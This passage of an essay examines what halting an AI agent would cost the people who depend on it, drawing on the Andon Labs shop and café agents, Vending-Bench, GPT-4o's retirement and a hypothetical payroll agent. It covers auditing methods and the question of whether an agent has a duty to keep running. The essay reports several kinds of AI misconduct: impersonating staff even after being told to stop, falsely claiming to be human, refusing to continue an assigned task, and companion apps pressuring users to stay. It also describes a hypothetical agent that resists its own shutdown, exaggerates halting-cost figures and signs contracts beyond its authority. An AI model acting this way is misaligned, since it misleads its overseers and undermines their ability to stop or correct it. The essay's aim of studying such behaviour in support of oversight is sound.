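The shop does have some commitments to third parties. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, changes to employees' schedules, and deals to sell artworks on consignment, under which an artist is usually paid only when a piece sells. If the shop closed, the artists would have to collect their work and find somewhere else to sell it. That would be a nuisance, but much less serious than a clinic being unable to open its patient records. According to the same page, Luna makes most of its decisions without human input and refers problems it can't solve to "the Board".

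Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written for the staff, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Stan describes how Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and decide whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

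An agent that planned to make itself costly to stop would need to remember, over a similar period, who relied on it and why their reliance was useful. Luna's lapse suggests that this would have been difficult for it, although a better memory system might fix that fairly quickly. Dependence can also grow as a by-product of good service, without a plan. Luna's poor memory doesn't rule that out, but the shop's weak sales make it unlikely. In August, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying an SFGATE article, described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

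### A café with its own suppliers

Andon Labs opened Andon Café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put another agent, Mona, in charge. Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini. Its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, a copy of an Associated Press report. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. It therefore took on more commitments itself than an agent given a shop whose lease the founders had already signed.

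The electricity contract reportedly runs for three years, and Mona is said to have chosen the supplier because it did not require a Swedish electronic ID. If so, the agent ended up with a long contract because of which company would deal with it, and nothing suggests that it wanted to be hard to stop. Other agents may well end up with long contracts the same way, since an agent without a legal identity can use only suppliers that don't ask for one, and some of those may insist on long terms. An auditor should therefore find out what else the agent could have signed before treating a long contract as a sign of strategy.

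PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did it again under a different colleague's name. This had nothing to do with avoiding a halt, but a principal who wants to limit an agent's growth also has to rely on instructions. An agent that interprets instructions this narrowly might respond to a ban on new customers by giving existing customers longer contracts.

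The baristas have corrected some of the agent's worst mistakes. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually put the strangest orders on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". People who can spot these mistakes could probably run the café themselves for a while if Andon Labs switched Mona off, so stopping it would cause little disruption. That would change if Mona one day did all the ordering so well that nobody else learned how.

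The café has not supported itself. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the day's takings. These figures are hard to reconcile with the PYMNTS headline, which said that business had boomed.

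Unlike the invented payroll agent, Mona would soon run out of money if its principal disappeared. On many days the café's takings would not cover the cost of the model, let alone wages, stock and electricity, so Andon Labs could end the experiment by no longer paying.

Mona has also become less useful to its customers and food suppliers. A Vietnamese report, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), says that Mona noticed in the summer that pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering all pastries and fresh food. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and groups of lunchtime customers walked out. An agent trying to make people depend on it would be unlikely to do this, unless it was also very bad at running a business.

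Kenh14 also reports that Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. The café stayed open, and one of its two baristas has worked there since April. Apparently nobody had to look for a new job or supplier because of the change. The baristas depend on a business that pays them, and Andon Labs can keep that business running with whichever model it chooses. The owner of the invented payroll agent might be able to do the same for most of his customers.

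### An agent that closed its own business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. The simulation had no procedure for closing, so it kept deducting the daily fee. The agent concluded that this was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. When the simulation told it to continue its mission, the agent refused on the grounds that the business no longer existed.

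The agent gave up over a problem that it could have solved by waiting for a delivery, even though it could achieve its goal only by continuing to trade. Under a simple version of the argument from instrumental convergence, we would expect it to try to keep going. Its giving up doesn't mean that the model was generally indifferent to profit. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human tester. With the same instructions, the model could do well in one run and fail in another.

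This should not reassure people who rely on agents much. Nobody relied on the simulated vending machine, but if the hypothetical payroll agent shut itself down after misreading a delivery date, the 200 firms using it would be as badly off as if a host had cut it off without warning. People who rely on an agent have a problem whether it is easy to stop or may stop at any moment, and a handover plan would help in either case.

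Andon Labs has also placed vending machines in real offices. Observer describes one at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where an agent called Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Another machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or very roughly $28 a user. Someone who has spent $28 on snacks and novelties has little reason to defend the machine. An agent that customers can talk into bankruptcy is also unlikely to last long enough for anyone to depend on it.

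### Users who opposed a halt

At least once, a company has brought back an AI model because users who depended on it complained. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described the loss as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they did.

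GPT-4o had no bank account or contracts and did nothing to resist its removal, yet its users' objections were enough to bring it back. OpenAI had immediately given them a replacement, GPT-5, in the same application, so the measured replacement time would probably have been zero. But the users who complained didn't regard GPT-5 as the same service, because they valued GPT-4o's manner as well as its answers. Losing that manner would matter little for payroll, since most people want their wages to be correct and don't mind who calculates them. For a companion or a tutor, it could account for most of the halting cost.

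OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That is still likely to be hundreds of thousands of people, and they were probably among the most attached. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead and retired the model on 13 February. Users had about two weeks' notice, whereas in August they had none, and most users had already moved to newer models during the previous six months. Both changes would reduce the loss that a halt causes, but it isn't possible to tell from one case which mattered more.

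GPT-4o's appeal may come partly from how OpenAI trained it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. Training a model on approval resembles giving an agent a customer retention target. It could produce a system that people are reluctant to lose, even if no one, including the system, planned for them to defend it.

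Some companion apps discourage users from leaving, at least for a few minutes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In roughly 40% of them, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. One of the six apps used no such pressure, so companion apps don't have to use it.

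This comes closer to self-perpetuation than anything at the shop or the café, because the replies keep a conversation going after the user has decided to end it. The apps' makers have an obvious commercial reason to want this, so the behavior can be explained without supposing that the models have goals of their own. The study measured how long people stayed in one conversation. It didn't test whether people who had received these replies would fight harder to keep the app from closing, which is how the replies would help protect it against a halt.

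### Whether any agent has done this on purpose

There is no sign that any of the agents described here built up dependence to avoid being stopped. In the tests that showed resistance, the models responded to a shutdown they already knew about. Luna and Mona took on staff and suppliers because they had instructions to run a business, and their principal was watching throughout. Nobody at the shop or the café seems to need the agent itself. GPT-4o gained some protection from its users, but nothing indicates that it sought them out for that reason.

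The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that agents don't behave this way. If half of all business agents built up dependence to protect themselves, there would still be a one in four chance that neither of two randomly chosen agents did. Luna and Mona also had little opportunity to build dependence, since they attracted few customers and lost money. The behaviour would also be hard to recognise. The seven vending machines were monitored for power-seeking, among other things, but a clinic login contract looks the same in the accounts whatever the agent's reason for signing it. An auditor would need a record of the agent's reasoning from the time, and even that might not reveal its real motive.

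There is much better evidence that dependence can protect a system when nobody intends it to than that agents build dependence deliberately. OpenAI had full control over GPT-4o and was already running its replacement, but it brought the model back because users objected. This happened in real deployment, not in an artificial test. Operators today therefore have more reason to expect accidental protection than a deliberate strategy, and they should find out who relies on an agent without waiting for signs of bad intent.

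Profitability may be the first of these conditions to change. Mona currently loses money, so stopping it costs little, and it can't run for long without someone funding it. Cheaper models or better management could change that without any change in the agent's goals. If a café agent covered its costs, its customers could still go to another café. Profitability would be more serious in an agent that runs payroll or clinic logins, because it could keep collecting fees and adding people who depend on it after its principal had gone.

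## Measuring what a halt would cost other people

An audit of how a halt would harm other people begins with a list of everyone who relies on the agent. The agent's customer list is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out people who rely on the agent without paying for it, such as the firms' employees and the clinics' patients in the invented payroll case.

### Who would lose what

A halt cuts customers off from the service they pay for. A firm that loses its payroll provider must work out wages by hand, or pay them late, until another provider takes over. The switch will happen sooner if the firm can export its wage records in a format other providers can read, and sooner still if it has already tried one of those providers.

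Counterparties to long contracts usually plan around them. A firm with a two-year payroll contract may have let its payroll clerk go, and a supplier may have bought equipment to fill the agent's orders. A clause letting another provider take over the contract or a refund of advance payments would limit the harm. The auditor should leave out contracts that would still bind the principal after a halt, such as the San Francisco shop's lease.

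Staff may go unpaid if only the agent can approve their wages, but a human with the authority to approve wages could fix this within a day. If the business closes, staff need new jobs, and their replacement time is however long it takes to find them.

Harm to users of infrastructure can start within minutes and reach people who have never dealt with the agent. For example, a nurse who can't log in can't check a patient's allergies. Paper copies of essential records reduce the harm from each day without logins, and a standby login system reduces the number of those days.

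Some people hold assets whose value depends on the agent, such as a blockchain agent's tokens, which a halt could make worthless. Advance notice does little for holders as a group, because the price will probably fall as soon as they hear of the halt, and anyone who sells before then passes the loss to the buyer. Dividing the agent's remaining funds among the holders would recover some of the loss. An auditor should enter the loss as a lump sum, because it happens only once.

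Finally, some people are attached to the agent itself. An equivalent service may not satisfy them, as with some GPT-4o users, so the time needed to find one is a poor measure of their loss. Advance notice and a way to keep old conversations might soften the loss, but an auditor has no good way to price it and should describe it in words.

One person can appear under several headings. A nurse may get her wages through the payroll agent and also use its login system. The auditor should count each of these losses once. The agent's own lost fees don't belong in the total, because the agent is not a dependant.

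### Adding up the losses

For losses that build up daily, the halting cost is the sum, over all dependants, of the daily loss times the days of replacement time that the notice period does not cover:

C(n) = Σ dᵢ × max(0, rᵢ − n)

Here n is the number of days' notice, dᵢ is what dependant i loses each day without the service, and rᵢ is that dependant's replacement time. The "max" means that a dependant with enough notice to switch loses nothing, and extra notice doesn't count as a gain.

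In the invented payroll case, the figures are:

| Dependants | Daily loss each | Replacement time | Cost with no notice | Cost with 10 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: 20 firms | $200 | 5 days | $20,000 | $0 |
| Day 180: 160 firms on monthly terms | $200 | 5 days | $160,000 | $0 |
| Day 180: 40 firms on two-year contracts | $200 | 15 days | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Day 180: 2 clinics (logins) | $5,000 | 20 days | $200,000 | $100,000 |
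| Day 180: total | | | $480,000 | $140,000 |

The number of firms grew tenfold and the cost of a halt grew 24-fold. If the agent had only added firms on the original terms, the cost on day 180 would have been $200,000. The longer replacement times of the 40 firms with two-year contracts added $80,000, and the clinics added another $200,000.

The first five days of notice save the most, $50,000 each, because every dependant is using that time to switch. Each of the next ten days saves $18,000, and each of the last five saves $10,000. Ten days' notice would also lower p*, the probability of harm that justifies a halt, from 24% to 7%, provided the halt can safely be delayed that long.

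The five-day replacement time for the 160 ordinary firms is the estimate most worth checking, because an error of one day changes the total by $32,000, compared with $10,000 for the clinics. An auditor might accept the five-day figure and spend all her time on the clinics because they are the most alarming dependants.

The daily losses are averages. No date is safe for halting the clinics' logins, but the loss from halting payroll depends on when payday falls. Suppose a firm loses $6,000 if payday falls within the five days it needs to switch, and nothing otherwise. With one payday every 30 days, the average loss is $1,000, the same as $200 a day for five days. If all 160 monthly firms pay on the same date, a halt just before it costs them $960,000 in total, and a halt just after it costs them nothing. For a service like this, the auditor should report the losses on the worst and best dates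 as well as the average.

### Losses the sum leaves out

The clinics' $5,000 a day might include cancelled appointments and overtime, but it doesn't include the harm to a patient who receives the wrong drug because nobody could open her records. An auditor could put a price on a death and add it to the total, but a reader of the total couldn't tell that a life was at stake. It seems better to state separately who could be seriously hurt, how likely that is and how soon it could happen.

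Losses can also spread from one dependant to another. If a clinic closes, the pharmacy next door loses business too. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) warns engineers in its subtitle that "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies". Suppose each dollar of loss causes another 20 cents of loss further along, which in turn causes 4 cents, and so on. The total is then $480,000 / (1 − 0.2), or $600,000. At 50 cents it would be $960,000. Nobody is likely to know this fraction accurately, so the auditor should show the result for several values.

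The formula also assumes that each dependant's replacement time is the same whether it leaves alone or with others. If the other payroll providers can together take on only 10 new firms a day, the last of 200 firms will wait 20 days, even if any one of them could normally switch in five days.

Substitutes may also fail at the same time as the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures can become correlated. American legislators have proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Darren Guccione, a security executive, who expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models. A rival payroll service that runs on the same model as the invented agent could replace it if a host stopped only that agent,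 but not if the developer withdrew the model. An audit therefore has to state exactly what would stop.

The auditor also won't know about some dependants. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks, said in October 2025 that dependence on third parties was particularly hard to track because data were limited and firms were not transparent. If large banks and their supervisors struggle with this, a single host will also struggle to trace dependants from a missing customer's phone number.

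Two independent lists of dependants can be used to estimate roughly how many are on neither. Suppose bank records show 150 firms paying the agent, support messages show 80 firms, and 60 firms are on both lists. The bank records then include 60 of the 80 firms that wrote in, or 75%. If they also include 75% of all the firms, there are about 200 in total. The two lists together cover 170, so about 30 are missing. This method still misses anyone who is unlikely to appear on either list, such as a clinic that uses the logins for free and never has a problem.

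### What bank supervisors measure

Bank supervisors have measured a similar problem for years. In *Global systemically important banks*, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, describes how it identifies the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The committee measures the impact of a failure and deliberately ignores its likelihood. This approach also suits agents, because C should not depend on whether anyone suspects the agent of being harmful.

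A bank's score has five equally weighted parts: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for all the banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000. The three indicators of interconnectedness are the bank's claims on other financial institutions, its debts to them and the securities it has issued. Within substitutability, payments and assets held for clients each count for a third, and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth.

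For example, a bank that handles 10% of the sample's payments scores 1,000 on that indicator. That adds about 333 points to its substitutability score and 67 to its overall score, roughly half of the 130 it needs to make the list.

An auditor could adapt both ideas. To measure substitutability, she could track the share of halting cost that comes from dependants who need more than 10 days to switch. In the invented case, that share rises from zero on day 0 to 67% on day 180. To measure interconnectedness, she could track the share that comes from dependants who provide an essential service to others. The two clinics alone account for 42% of the halting cost.

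Other parts of the method transfer badly. In 2013 the committee found that substitutability was affecting the scores of dominant payment, underwriting and custody banks more than it had intended, so it capped the substitutability score at 500 points, which adds at most 100 points to the overall score. A bank that handled every payment in the sample would not make the list on that basis alone, although supervisors can add a bank by judgement. An auditor of agents should not copy the cap, because she is looking for small agents that nobody can replace.

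The scores are also relative. The Basel Committee notes that a correction to one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample. If the cost of halting every agent doubled, their relative scores would stay the same, even though the firms and clinics would lose twice as much. A host deciding whether to stop one agent needs to know the loss in money.

Financial authorities have begun applying these ideas to AI suppliers. A Financial Stability Board report (2025) includes a case study of financial institutions' reliance on a few AI providers and covers how critical, concentrated and substitutable those providers are. The report is about companies that supply AI, so an agent that itself becomes a supplier could easily go unnoticed.

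### Who should supply the figures

An agent that benefits from continuing also benefits from a high estimate of C. Suppose the hypothetical payroll agent tells the host that the clinics would need 60 days to replace their logins when they would really need 20. The estimated halting cost rises to $880,000 and p* rises from 24% to 44%. A plausible exaggeration of the replacement time is enough to do this, even if the agent reports the dependants and their daily losses accurately.

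The daily losses and replacement times should therefore come from the dependants where possible. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance set a precedent by requiring financial firms themselves to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, as A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* explains. A host could ask each clinic for a similar record of what it uses the agent for and what it would do without it.

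Dependants can exaggerate the losses from a halt as well. They would suffer those losses but may suffer little of the harm the agent could do to others, so they also gain from a high estimate. Another payroll provider has the opposite bias. It wants their business, so it will probably promise a quick switch. The auditor can check that promise by asking the provider to sign a contract that pays the clinic for every day of delay.

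Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that a model's account of its own behaviour can't establish that someone authorised that behaviour, and that operators need records the AI can't alter. Similarly, an agent's own account can't establish who depends on it, but operators can use bank transfers and login records to see who used the service and how often.

The Basel rules deal with biased assessors by requiring stronger justification for proposals that fit their bias. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification for an adjustment that would lower the bank's capital requirement than for one that would raise it, and the reverse is true for authorities elsewhere. A host could likewise ask for stronger evidence when an agent's figures favour the agent.

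An agent facing a halt gains from a high estimate of what the halt would cost other people, but if that cost is capped, an agent seeking more customers gains from a low one. If the auditor collects an estimate each time the agent asks to expand, and uses the same estimate when someone proposes a halt, the agent has less to gain from misstating it in either direction.

### Stand-down drills and planned outages

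Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" in late 2026. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The organisation must also run the drill on teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how such a drill might work. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued supplier message and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the tasks passed to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky suggests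 an outside evaluator and does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. If the invented payroll agent stops halfway through a payday, some employees will have their wages, some will not, and some payments will still be on their way. A new provider that can't tell who has been paid may pay people twice or not at all.

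A drill on simulated tasks shows whether the agent stops, but not what those who depend on it would lose. An ordinary shutdown procedure doesn't measure that loss either. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, a set of instructions for retiring AI systems, tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools. An agency could do all this without finding out who relied on the agent. If it deleted the memory before firms had copied their wage records, those firms would also take longer to replace the agent.

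A short planned outage provides better evidence about dependants. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes how Google began doing this with test servers that its engineers were not supposed to use for real services. Experimental services used them anyway and gradually became critical, so an outage of a few hours caused "widespread consternation". Now the servers' owners send out a warning every quarter and then block everything except a short list of exempt services for several hours, lifting the block quickly if a major problem appears. Afterwards they get a list of the services that should not have been relying on the servers, and they help move those services elsewhere.

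Reliable services may need deliberate outages more than unreliable ones do. Google's *Service Level Objectives* warns that users build on the performance they get, even when the provider promised less. A payroll agent that has never missed a payday gives firms no reason to keep a fallback.

An auditor can test an estimate of halting cost with a short planned outage, and she should write down her prediction first. In the hypothetical payroll case, she might switch off the clinics' logins for half a day at a quiet time, with paper records ready and someone standing by to restore access. The formula predicts a loss of about $5,000 for the two clinics. If they lose $15,000, the estimated daily loss is probably too low. If a pharmacy calls to ask why it can't confirm prescriptions, she has found another dependant. It would add $100,000 to the halting cost if its losses and replacement time matched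 a clinic's.

The outage still can't show how long replacement takes. Clinics may manage on paper for half a day but be in serious trouble after three days, and a warning lets people prepare in ways they can't before a sudden halt. The best test of replacement time is to move a few dependants to another provider and time the switch. If five of the 40 firms with two-year contracts switched in an average of nine days, the estimated cost for all 40 might fall from $120,000 to $72,000. Firms that volunteer are probably the ones that find switching easiest, so the auditor should choose the firms at random if she can.

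Rehearsing a halt can lower its cost as well as measure it. For example, a clinic that has worked from paper twice this year will lose less the third time. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recommends that operators rehearse essential work without the AI so that dependence never makes it impractical to withdraw the AI's authority.

### When the agent wants to stop

These costs don't depend on whether the agent resists. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers an AI whose main goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only because it can't yet achieve that goal. The designers put it inside two nested sandboxes, which are software barriers that limit what it can reach. They make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape it. A simple button outside the inner sandbox turns the AI off. An AI that becomes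 dangerously capable should therefore escape and press the button.

Conitzer lists dependence among the concerns about this design. If the inner sandbox holds for years, people may come to rely heavily on the AI, perhaps even for their survival. The AI could then find a way out and shut itself down, as its designers intended, and the people who depend on it would have no notice. To make this less likely, Conitzer suggests that the ways out should be puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that any shutdown would happen before many people relied on it.

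People might be able to go back to an earlier, less capable version. Conitzer thinks this could work if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate, but warns that earlier versions may shut down too if the escape became possible because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery. In the hypothetical payroll case, a willing shutdown on day 180 would cost $480,000, the same as a forced one. The cost would fall to $50,000 if the previous version could take over everything within a day, but would stay at $480,000 if that version also shut itself down.

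An agent that wanted to be allowed to stop would have reason to understate what a halt would cost other people, because a low figure would make people more willing to agree. An auditor would therefore need figures from a source other than the agent.

### Warning signs

An auditor who can't do a full calculation every month can watch for changes that usually push the halting cost up:

- The halting cost rises faster than the number of customers.
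- Contract terms get longer, especially without a principal's approval.
- Customers can't export their data, or other providers can't read what they export.
- The agent takes on roles outside its original task.

The invented payroll agent shows the first, second and fourth signs. Suppose it took on its first clinic's logins on day 90, when it had about 110 firms, 20 of them on two-year contracts. The cost of halting it would have jumped from about $150,000 to $250,000 that day, but a chart of customer numbers would have shown nothing unusual.

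Each sign can have an innocent cause. For example, the average loss per customer from a halt rises when the agent takes on larger customers. The signs are still worth following up because the dependants would lose just as much whatever the cause. Export is the easiest to check. The auditor can ask for one firm's wage records, give them to another payroll provider and see whether it can run the next payday from them.

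## Whether other people's dependence gives an agent a duty to continue

The invented payroll agent answered a request to stop by describing unpaid wages and patients turned away. A host could accept every figure in that answer and still stop the agent, because a high halting cost is a reason to be careful about a halt, which is weaker than a duty to keep something running. To get from the cost to the duty, the agent needs an argument. At its strongest, it goes like this:

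1. A halt will harm people.
2. Those people relied on the agent reasonably.
3. Anyone who leads others to rely on them has a duty not to let them down.
4. Only continued operation can fulfil that duty.

So the agent must continue.

This reasoning works in some ordinary cases. A surgeon whose shift ends halfway through an operation can't walk out. Her patient relied on her and nobody else can take over for the next hour, so her duty to the patient is in practice a duty to continue. Anyone who rejects the payroll agent's argument should be able to explain how its case differs from hers.

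### What people relied on, and for how long

Halting the agent without notice on day 180 would harm people. With 20 days' notice, the estimated harm falls to zero, because even the clinics would have replaced their logins before it stopped. The agent can therefore truthfully claim only that a sudden halt would do harm.

Most of the dependants relied on the agent reasonably. The employees and patients had no say, and a firm that signed on day 100 had seen wages go out correctly and had no sign that the owner was missing. A firm that knew the owner had vanished but signed for two years anyway to get a discount accepted that risk and has less reason to complain.

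Reasonable reliance also has a time limit. A firm on monthly terms can count on this month's payroll and perhaps the next, but hardly on payroll in three years. The last of the two-year contracts expires on day 910, so the existing commitments can't support a duty to keep running after that. An agent that kept renewing contracts would always have somebody relying on it, and by its own argument it could never stop.

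### What a promise adds

The idea that leading others to rely on you creates a duty is most plausible when you have made a promise. T. M. Scanlon's influential account of why people must keep promises starts from the assurance a promise provides. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with Scanlon's story of a guilty secret. A man asks someone who knows an embarrassing story about him to promise not to tell it. He would have behaved the same way without the promise, so he gains only the assurance.

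The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting principle of fidelity, which Scanlon calls Principle F. Suppose A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something. A knows that B wants assurance about it, acts to give that assurance, and has good reason to think B is assured. Both of them know all of this. A must then do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification.

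In the payroll case, the 40 firms with two-year contracts come closest to meeting these conditions. The agent told them that wages would go out on time in order to win their signatures, and both sides understood this. The clinics' patients meet almost none of the conditions, because the agent never told them anything. Stephen Darwall, who has a different theory of promising, points out that the other person must also be free to refuse a promise, and nobody gave the patients that chance. So the patients, who have the most to lose from a halt, have no promise from the agent.

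Critics, including Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003), have argued that Scanlon's account is circular. B's obvious reason for trusting A is that A has promised and so has an obligation. But if the obligation exists only because B trusts A, it can't have been B's reason for trusting A. Kolodny and Wallace suggested that a social practice of promising supplies the initial trust. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that his account implies that some people can't make binding promises when they clearly can.

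The payroll firms can avoid this circularity because their reason for trust didn't depend on the agent feeling any obligation. They had a contract and expected a court to enforce it. That makes their reliance reasonable, but it also suggests they were relying on the owner's liability more than on any duty of the software.

Without a promise, an expectation often creates no duty. A café that has opened every morning for ten years has led its regulars to expect coffee, but it is still free to close. Joseph Raz and David Owens have argued that theories like Scanlon's fail to explain why expectations that come from promises create obligations when so many others don't. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's narrower account, a promise invites someone to rely on the promiser by planning around what they will do. Breaking it wrongs that person only if they lose something as a result. On her view, the agent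 invited the clinics to rely on it when it took over their logins, but stopping would not wrong them if they already had a working replacement, because they would lose nothing.

Scanlon also has weaker principles for people who have raised expectations without promising anything. According to the Pomona College notes, these allow someone to give a warning instead of doing what the other person expected. Some philosophers, including Neil MacCormick, think that even a promise creates only a duty to prevent the losses that come from relying on it, so a timely warning would always be enough. Most philosophers disagree. The disagreement matters much more for the 40 firms, which might insist on the service itself, than for the patients, who have no promise and would presumably accept any arrangement that kept their records available.

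### Starting to help and then stopping

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, gives the patients a better claim. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, covers people who undertake to help others, paid or unpaid. The rule, which the Kansas courts restate in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Store*, applies to services that the helper should recognise as necessary to protect another person or their property. The helper is liable for physical harm that results from a lack of reasonable care, if the carelessness made the harm more likely or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the help. Section 324A, which the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, extends similar protection to third persons, who could include a patient when a clinic hires someone to keep its records accessible.

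Both rules cover only physical harm. A patient who receives the wrong drug because nobody could open her records might have a claim, but an employee whose wages arrive a week late would not, at least under these sections. This part of tort law therefore gives the firms little help beyond the promise they already have. It may give the patients a claim even without a promise. An agent that cites the firms' contracts and the patients' safety as if they supported a single duty is combining two different claims.

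Under the commentary to section 323, a helper may normally stop at any time and for any reason, including dislike of the person he is helping. But if his help has left that person worse off, either because half-finished help has increased the danger or because they turned down other help while relying on his, he must take reasonable care to stop safely, or continue until he can. Suppose a driver picks up an injured hiker on a busy road. He must not leave her on an empty one, but he can take her to a hospital instead of looking after her until she recovers.

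The clinics fit this exception because they gave up their previous login system when they signed with the agent. This is probably the closest tort law comes to supporting the agent's conclusion. But the exception requires service to continue only until it can end safely, which takes about 20 days in the invented example.

Courts have had to decide what counts as starting to help. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there should be no alcohol at a party in their home, but did nothing to enforce this. The Illinois Supreme Court held that stating an intention without acting on it was not an undertaking. In *Courtright v. Design Irrigation, Inc*, a company had begun work under a contract and not finished it. The trial court treated this as a simple failure to perform, which would support only a claim for breach of contract, but the Michigan appeal court disagreed. The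 cases suggest that, under these rules, actually running a clinic's logins counts for much more than an agent's assurance that it will always be available.

It may also matter who approached whom. Under Guam's 18 GCA § 55302, an unpaid helper who persuades someone to entrust them with a task by asking for it must perform it fully. Other unpaid helpers may stop whenever they like. The payroll agent charges fees, so the statute is only a rough guide, but the distinction seems sensible. An agent that talked the clinics into handing over their logins would owe them more than one the clinics had approached themselves. Even so, it would owe them only the service they had agreed on, not indefinite operation.

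### Whether software can owe a duty

The argument so far assumes that the agent can have duties. Under current law it can't, although legal scholars have debated for decades whether this should change. Kolt traces the modern discussion to a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum on legal personhood for artificial intelligence, and treats who should be liable when an agent does harm as an open question.

Whether software could have a moral duty is harder to settle. A guide dog keeps its owner out of traffic, but few people would say it has a duty to do so, though its trainer has a duty to train it well. Unlike a dog, an AI agent can discuss what it owes its customers, but that may not be enough to give it a duty. Principle F requires A to have intentions and to know what B knows, and people disagree about whether today's systems do either.

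If the agent can't owe a duty, somebody else may, most obviously the owner, who set the agent up, took the fees and left it without a contact interval. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), someone who carelessly lets others believe that a transaction is on his account can be liable to those who reasonably act on that belief and lose by it. A host that decides to halt the agent also has to take some care, because it now knows about the clinics. Both owe care to the dependants, but neither has to provide it through this particular agent. The owner's disappearance leaves nobody to carry out his duty, but it doesn't transfer that duty to the software.

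If the agent can have duties, however, it must accept the ones that come with its role as well as the ones that keep it running. The American Law Institute states that an agent must act only within its actual authority and obey its principal's lawful instructions. A payroll agent that took its duties seriously would have asked, well before day 180, whether it still had the authority to sign two-year contracts. If it didn't ask, and cited a duty only when someone wanted to stop it, a host would have good reason to be suspicious.

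### What would fulfil the duty

The weakest premise is that an agent can avoid letting people down only by continuing to operate. A duty not to let people down is a duty to prevent their loss, and there are usually several ways to prevent it.

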